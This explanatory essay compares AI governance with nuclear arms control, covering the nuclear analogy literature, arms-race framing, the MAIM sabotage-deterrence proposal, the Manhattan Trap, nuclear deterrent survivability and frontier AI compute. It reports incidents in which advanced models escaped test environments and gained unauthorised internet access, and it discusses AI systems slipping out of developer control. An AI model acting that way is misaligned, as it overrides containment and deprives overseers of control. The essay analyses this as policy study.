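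Private contractors built American missiles, just as private companies build AI, but the contractors sold them to the government rather than the public. AI companies have millions of customers and good commercial reasons to find more. A plainer difference is that anyone can copy an open-weight model by downloading it, and then faces no second obstacle comparable to delivering a warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that a state that acquires a nuclear warhead still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, and that export controls cover those as well.

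The last row of the table comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude old one changes how other states treat it. They describe AI's value as continuous, like that of engines or electricity, because it depends on how well the technology performs. They allow one exception, a "superintelligence" that would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

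### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace". She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, history or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military uses of AI.

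Those rules affect how much weight Hatz's conclusions deserve. A writer who thinks the comparison is worthless is unlikely to search nuclear history for advice on AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who expected the comparison to be useful. She discusses the critics, but mostly to answer them.

She sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

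Much of the work on early development, which covers the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at control, concerns secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign to persuade physicists to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord looked at how much Soviet spies learned from the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build something powerful. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for safety.

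The security studies are about rival states. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

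The IAEA is the most imitated institution, and it also draws a great deal of criticism. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, and the agency has often struggled to enforce its rules. Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic by comparison. That work proposes, for instance, that AI developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as operators of nuclear plants do. This is probably the easiest lesson to transfer, since a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent.

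Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where nobody could copy the nuclear institution. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people say exactly how AI competition differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. And it makes bolder options respectable, because serious officials once proposed giving atomic energy to an international authority.

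The warnings seem the strongest of these, since we can learn from a failed policy even when the technologies differ. The argument about bold options is weaker. The 1946 proposals show that governments will discuss radical ideas after a shock, but the proposals failed, so they offer no evidence that a similar plan would work for AI. Nuclear weapons are also only one case, as several researchers in her sample concede.

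### Does the nuclear frame promise too much control?

Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison is harmful. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as an export cartel whose members control materials that nobody can build a bomb without. They argue that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. If open models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling frontier models won't control those uses. Governments that treat AI like nuclear weapons will therefore expect more control than they can get.

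They also argue that AI is only one of several things that make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. A supply of physics PhDs is another, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. This comparison isn't very convincing. A physicist takes years to train and can work on only one project at a time. A company can withhold an AI model before release, but once it publishes the weights, a million people can use the model.

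Much of their criticism applies to non-proliferation rather than to limits agreed between rivals. SALT capped missile launchers without restricting nuclear power or controlling the world's uranium. Washington and Beijing could similarly restrict a particular military use of AI without affecting hospitals and banks. According to Hatz, proposals for AI arms control often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities, partly because broad bans would be so hard to enforce.

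Fujimoto and Benz (2026) keep the nuclear comparison for military AI, arguing in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the dangers are on a comparable scale, that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could trust, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The claim about scale assumes what critics dispute, and familiarity makes an analogy useful for teaching but doesn't show that it is accurate. The historical record is a better reason, because no other field offers as many cases of enemies agreeing to limit weapons they already had.

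Another reply is that the nuclear order never provided the control people now credit it with. According to the essay that Minval Politika translated, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up largely because of the cost, and Israeli aircraft attacked those of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, joined the treaty only in 1992. The essay uses this record to warn against copying the nuclear system, but the record also helps the other side of the argument. In 1963 John F. Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, far more than there are even now, so a system that fails to stop some countries can still be worth having.

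Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for widely available products. That makes sense for AI in medicine or air traffic control, but it helps less between military rivals. Governments follow aviation standards partly because none of them gains when an airliner crashes, whereas a government that expects AI to help it win wars has a motive to cheat.

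### Does AI need a Hiroshima?

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, called for a world body to take charge of the bomb. Her editorial was titled "One World or None", and a book of essays with the same title, by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. Nothing has yet prompted a similar public response to AI. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that politicians are therefore trying to win support for costly rules against a danger that remains abstract to most voters.

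But Hiroshima did not bring nuclear weapons under control. The Baruch Plan failed, and the hotline and the test ban came only after the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Minval Politika's translation describes how, in October 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to escort home an American spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. A near miss frightened the leaders into talking, which the destruction of two cities had not done. An AI catastrophe also might not encourage restraint. If people blamed it on an enemy, it could easily speed up the competition.

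The AI incidents of 2026 might count as near misses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Foreign Affairs article argues that these incidents are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, because they were remote from ordinary life and caused no large-scale damage. That may well be right about the public, but détente depends more on leaders. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI models, and Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, publicly agreed, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. Washington announced its incident channel with Beijing in the same month.

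The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused any of this, but it weakens the claim that only a catastrophe can get decision-makers to act. So far the results look more like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than the 1972 limits on missile numbers.

The incidents are still poor evidence in one respect, because the 2026 reports are American companies' accounts of their own products and a Chinese official has to take a competitor's word for them. Other countries could detect Soviet and American atmospheric tests for themselves. McNamara raises a related problem with expert warnings: the scientists who helped to shape nuclear arms control mostly worked on government programmes, while AI experts have closer ties to businesses that stand to gain or lose from regulation.

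### Is it an arms race?

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds weapons because the other does. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) traces the idea's popularity to the naval rivalry of the late nineteenth century. It regards most claims that an arms race is under way as political rhetoric, often meant to win more spending. Navies could at least count battleships, but it is much less clear how to measure who is ahead in AI, or how a better model adds to national power.

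The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge suggests that people have mistaken a fight between companies for a fight between countries. The leading American and Chinese AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum contest for market share, but their countries need not be. It adds that the metaphor harms everyone else, because it makes AI policy in a middle-sized country seem like picking a side.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none, unless the leader uses a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable the rival. They also think that rapid progress by a leader tends to speed up its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods largely to itself. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1. Arbel and Tokson's explanation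 is that competitors had learned from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Distillation also helps followers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If Arbel and Tokson are right about these leaks, Washington has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, because an American slowdown would also slow, though not stop, the companies that learn from American models. They acknowledge that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate instead of following. They also name two technologies, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, in which the leaders have stayed ahead for decades.

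Defenders of the term "arms race" can point to what governments are doing. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what people intend. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the label for AI competition as a whole but accept that military uses of AI could produce a real arms race, which seems the right distinction.

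Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can help create one, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. Correcting the description afterward may not change much. The United States, for example, kept adding missiles for years after satellites had shown how few the Soviet Union had.

### Nuclear winter as an alternative

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, crops fail and famine spreads to countries that took no part in the war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, who wrote it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, object that the 2023 extinction statement invites people to imagine AI as a sudden blast. They think this kind of all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. They say AI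 is already disrupting society through disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake media.

Their comparison is useful because it draws attention to damage that spreads through connected systems and to how long experts can miss the most important danger. Scientists recognised nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly four decades after the first bombs (Physics Today, 2026). They are still revising the details, with new findings from the latest climate models and a UN-mandated panel due to report in 2027 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

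But nuclear winter has a single cause, nuclear war, which governments know how to avoid. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list come from millions of people using AI every day, rather than from one decision that a leader could refuse to take. The analogy also does little to avoid all-or-nothing thinking, since a severe nuclear winter could starve much of humanity. Disinformation and polarisation are serious, but they don't cover the possibility that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. The essay treats talk of "machine overlords" as a distraction, which was easier to defend in February 2024 than after the incidents of 2026.

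Nuclear winter may be more useful for showing how governments can have a selfish reason to be careful, though the essay doesn't use it this way. If the theory is right, a country that launched a first strike would ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back. Physics Today credits such findings with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan, although both had other reasons to negotiate. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could likewise harm the country that built it, which would give each government a similar reason to be careful. That reason would not apply to a system that harmed only the enemy.

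### Which differences matter for détente

AI's many civilian uses matter less than critics suggest. Limiting AI in general would mean giving up large civilian benefits, but two governments could still agree to keep it out of a particular weapon or decision. The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is not decisive either, since the missile ceilings of 1972 owed more to nuclear parity and satellite monitoring than to a recent shock. Rivals can also negotiate whether or not "arms race" is an accurate term, provided that both want to avoid the same outcome.

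Private ownership is an obstacle, but governments can address it through national law. A president can only promise what companies at home will obey, so that law has to come before an international limit or along with it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

The speed of AI progress is harder to deal with. SALT II took seven years to negotiate. If talks on AI took as long, a definition of dangerous models based on their abilities in the first year would be badly out of date by the last. A hotline avoids this problem because it is useful whichever model causes the crisis. Copying does the most damage to non-proliferation, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

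The most important difference for a bilateral limit is probably that nuclear weapons have binary value, while AI's value, according to Horowitz and Kahn, is continuous. They raise this as an objection to the nuclear comparison, but if they are right, it should make détente easier. A country that cheated a little would gain only a little, as with missiles in 1972, so imperfect verification might be good enough. However, Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that experts in Silicon Valley foresee "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model trains a better successor, within a couple of years. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a lasting lead, because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down. If they are wrong, a small hidden lead could be decisive, as a few hidden bombs could have been in 1946.

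## Could the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race as mutual destruction restrained nuclear war?

If a small lead in AI could become decisive, a government that has fallen behind has a reason to attack the leader before that happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this danger could help keep the peace, because rival states can deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which prepares training data.

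MAIM is meant to avoid the hardest part of a treaty. Each government would rely on its own spies and saboteurs, so the two sides could begin without trust, inspectors or a signed agreement. Its proponents reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

### From espionage to missile strikes

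The scheme starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state with sole possession of it could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else. Some of those weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, would give the state great power but leave its rivals able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, while others might remove even that ability. Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its system, so they have a motive to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

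The most likely route to such a lead is recursive self-improvement without human researchers, which the three call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses for a government that saw this coming. It would begin by spying on the rival's AI developers. Next it might covertly interfere with a project to make the model worse than its developers expected. It could then mount open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and after that strike them with missiles, though the three doubt that missiles would be necessary. The top rung consists of attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

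They consider data centres very hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from a hypersonic missile. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. So they claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, whether or not their governments recognise it.

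They expect that keeping it stable will take work. Each government should tell the other how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. The two should agree not to fortify their data centres and should build them far from cities. They should allow enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, perhaps by AI inspectors that report only a verdict. They should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which the threat might not deter. The three see this as a stopgap until the two sides can verify each other's conduct.

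### How far the parallel with nuclear deterrence goes

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | The completion of a project that would give one state dominance |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project is finished |
| What it must detect | Nuclear explosions on its own soil | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |
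| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means to reach and disable the project |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | Data centres |
| What happens if the threat fails | Both countries are destroyed | One side gains a decisive lead, or the two go to war |

The most important difference is that a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival's project is complete, and so before it can be certain what the project would have achieved, whereas a country with a second-strike capability can wait until it is certain that an enemy has attacked. A country that relies on sabotage therefore needs a visible line that the rival must cross, a way to detect the crossing in time, and a target it can hit.

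Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to stay exposed, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed. But the superpowers were free to protect the weapons they would retaliate with, which let them stay calm in a crisis. MAIM has no obvious equivalent, because a rival that finished its project first might be able to prevent any later attack.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that MAD depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also compares MAIM unfavourably with MAD, partly because a government may not know who sabotaged its project.

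In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM and MAD differ in structure and say they used the parallel mainly for teaching. They reply that the scheme doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, because a developer who expects sabotage may be deterred whoever carries it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is more accurate than the one with MAD but less comforting, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

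### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from nearly the same premises but recommend an agreement. They were replying to people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. The case for that programme assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that a race would then be self-defeating.

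First, the race could start a war. If the United States understands what superintelligence would do, China presumably does too, and it would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited attack was less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid this risk in only three cases. China might not have noticed the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but it would expect that only if the race were very close, and then neither side could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies can't steal the work it needs to keep up.

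Second, the winner of the race would be more likely to lose control of the system it built. A gradual lead would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so the advantage is decisive only if the system's abilities leap ahead. That leap would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The third danger is domestic. A system that could overpower every foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, and could make a coup much easier. An American project might therefore end democracy in the United States, even though it was meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rule.

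Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race otherwise. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, an agreement might hold even if inspectors missed a great deal.

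The argument depends, however, on the value of 2 given to winning alone. A leader who expected to control superintelligence and use it well might put that at 12, and racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman say the two countries are not in. They describe a similar case themselves, in which a government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own project and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the government holds back, and decides to go ahead. So the argument should persuade leaders who take loss of control seriously, but it gives others little reason to stop.

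Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this is doubtful because companies already train frontier models to sell to the public, and a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

### When would a rival race, wait or strike?

Neither work spells out the choice facing the country that is behind, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that country's government scores its own position from 0 (dominated or destroyed) to 100 (at peace with its independence intact). It doesn't know whether the leading country's project would produce a decisive advantage.

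| Choice of the government that is behind | Score if the leader's project would be decisive | Score if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Race | 30 | 80 |
| Strike | 60 | 40 |

Waiting is the best choice if the alarm is false, but disastrous if it is true. Racing offers some chance of catching up, but it costs money and makes an accident more likely. A strike may stop a dangerous project, but it risks war, and if the project was harmless, the government took that risk for nothing.

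Let *p* now be the probability that the project would be decisive. Waiting is worth 100 − 100*p*, racing 80 − 50*p*, and striking 40 + 20*p*. The government does best to wait while *p* is below 40%, to race between 40% and about 57%, and to strike above that.

The ranges depend heavily on these assumptions. If sabotage only delays a decisive project, so that the 60 falls to 20, a strike is never the best choice. If sabotage is covert and does little harm when the alarm is false, so that the 40 rises to 75, sabotage becomes the government's best choice once *p* passes about 29%. Covert methods that do little harm therefore make a missile strike less likely but sabotage on weak evidence more likely.

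Information is valuable here too. At a *p* of 50%, the best choice in the original table is to race, for an average score of 55. A government that could first find out which kind of project it faced would wait if the project was harmless and strike if it was decisive, for an average of 80. That supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that a standoff would give both sides a reason to accept inspections. But the leader of a decisive project would have a strong reason to refuse them.

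Stalin faced something like this choice in 1945 and decided to race. He could not have attacked the American plants, whereas a cyberattack today can cross an ocean. But the United States could reach its rivals, and it also held back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not carry out an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States clearly consider preventive attacks on dangerous projects, but it is much less clear that they will carry them out against a major power.

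### Red lines, speed and the risk of war

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the scheme against seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI would rather prevent the development of superintelligence altogether, so it shares the scheme's aim but doubts its method. Three conditions concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Two concern credibility, since the state making the threat must have the means and the will to carry it out. The last two are that the target would lose more than it gained by crossing the line and that it responds to potential losses and gains at all.

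MIRI thinks MAIM fails mainly because it's hard to tell when a developer has crossed the red line. AI already helps with AI research and will help a little more each year, so a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which looks like grounds for an attack. Inspections might reveal how far the developer had got, but MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and the threat isn't credible until inspections can show when someone has crossed the line.

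Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation on their own is a clear enough line. They add that threats can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. The example doesn't quite fit, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, while an automated research programme might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

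A related problem is that AI can advance quickly without visible warning. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government that fears such a surprise can wait for better evidence and risk acting too late, or attack on the evidence it has. Its rival knows this and may also want to strike first.

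Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They may be right, but MAIM works best if progress is fast enough to leave a rival behind and slow enough for the rival to see it happening. Many people put China only months behind the United States, so if the recursion is slow, China can catch up and has no need to attack, whereas if it takes days, sabotage comes too late.

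Even if the rival does see it, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI expects sabotage to do little more than delay a project, because developers can notice the damage and go back to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of war games, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, but both sides kept building.

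Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years. They also say that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful, because a developer that must protect itself against sabotage has less to spend on research. This is a much lower standard than the one for MAD, which would have failed if it had only delayed nuclear war. A delay in AI development would be worth having if governments used it to negotiate.

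The danger of war is harder to answer. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND critique, which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia and misread what it saw. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposal. That is partly true, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had proposed the policy. But a government that adopts the policy has to prepare attacks and persuade its rival that it will carry them out, and in a crisis the rival could easily mistake those preparations for the start of an attack.

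Some critics would put the red line much earlier. MIRI suggests drawing it at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor and block, though this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out its data centres, hardens them and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient.

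Hendrycks and his co-authors would see that kind of hardening as a provocation. Whether they are right depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment offers one country total dominance. In that case resilience is the safer policy, and a pledge not to attack would fit well with hotlines and incident notices. If there is a sudden leap, a well-protected data centre is what a rival would fear most. Both governments can see, without settling the question now, that a public pledge would do less harm than a missile strike on the wrong building.

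### If dangerous AI needs few chips

MAIM depends on industrial scale even more than a treaty does, because inspectors can ask for records or interview staff, while a saboteur has to know what to attack. If better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let a developer build a dangerous system on a modest number of chips, an attacker may not be able to find it. Blocking supplies of the newest chips would also matter less. Katzke and Futerman admit that the same changes would make their proposed agreement harder to verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could help in the far future if development becomes less centralised or needs less computing, but those inspectors would still have to know where to look.

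Cheap AI might also remove part of the reason for sabotage. If many countries can build a powerful system, none has a monopoly that would let it dominate the others. The most capable model might still need enormous data centres, which governments could keep threatening. But that threat would not stop small states or criminals from using an older model, or anyone from using copies of a finished model that had already been taken elsewhere. MAIM could therefore restrain, at most, great powers competing for the lead.

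### Could AI expose submarines and mobile missiles?

MAIM assumes that superintelligence might let one country escape nuclear retaliation. The missile limits of 1972 worked because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could escape it, so the assumption matters for nuclear arms control as well as for AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors mention three ways AI might undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. It could help to find submarines, making the ocean "transparent". It could locate the mobile launchers that now survive by moving around. Or it could help to build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived the first strike. There is some reason for concern about the launchers, because software can already search satellite images much faster than people can. But Hendrycks and his co-authors offer no evidence that anyone is close to achieving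 any of the three.

The political scientist James Fearon makes the opposing case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to carry out an extraordinarily complex operation correctly the first time, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead.

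Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and 20 mobile launchers on land, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each submarine and a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all five submarines 59% of the time and all 20 launchers 36% of the time, but destroys everything only about 21% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads, so no sane leader would attack at those odds. But the chances may not be independent. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose all of them at once, and a country with few submarines would be most vulnerable.

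On present evidence Fearon's case is stronger, since the forces exist and no one has the means to find them all. But governments act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a leader who thought a rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might order a preventive attack, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its deterrent was about to fail.

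A government with such fears could respond less drastically by building more warheads and launchers, or by keeping them ready to fire at shorter notice. Either step would undo part of what arms control achieved, and the government could take it before there was proof that AI could find a submarine.

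## How much industry does it take to build, copy and run advanced AI?

Inspectors and saboteurs both need sites large enough to find. Whether advanced AI depends on such sites varies with the activity: training a frontier model before anyone else has one, reproducing its abilities a year or two later, copying finished weights by theft or download, or running those weights, which also takes machines. People describe all of these activities as "industrial scale", but only training at the frontier clearly qualifies. The activities are much harder to separate in a nuclear programme, because every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whoever designed it.

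### What the first bombs took

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 130,000 people, most of them to build or run plants. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took about three-fifths of the money, and one of its buildings was half a mile long. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took another fifth and covered more than 500 square miles. Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took about 4%.

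So the ideas cost much less than the material, and each bomb used up its material when it exploded. By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced three bombs, including the one it tested in New Mexico. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still had to build the mines, the reactors and the rest of the industry needed to make it.

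Later nuclear powers had an easier time because they knew a bomb would work and because enrichment plants became smaller and harder to spot, but they all still needed the plants.

### Training a frontier model first

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the record is probably higher by now, but companies rarely disclose their figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that training Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

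The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip does per second. The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, and a reasonable round figure for its useful speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With 100,000 of them, the Grok 4 run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

That speed is about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak, which is a bit generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the version of the chip that Nvidia made for China. At 20%, every duration in this example doubles. At the paper's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the final run would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion.

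Developers spend less on the final training run than on the experiments, generated training data and unreleased models that come before it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on final runs.

The sites have grown to match. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. Microsoft plans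 to reach 2,263 megawatts at a single site in Wisconsin in 2028. These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The New Carlisle data centre has cost about $35 billion by Epoch's estimate, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project. This comparison somewhat overstates the spending on building AI, because much of the money pays for serving customers and only some of it for training new models. But AI spending is also larger as a share of the economy. Data centres, AI hardware and networking accounted for 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according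 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with around 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

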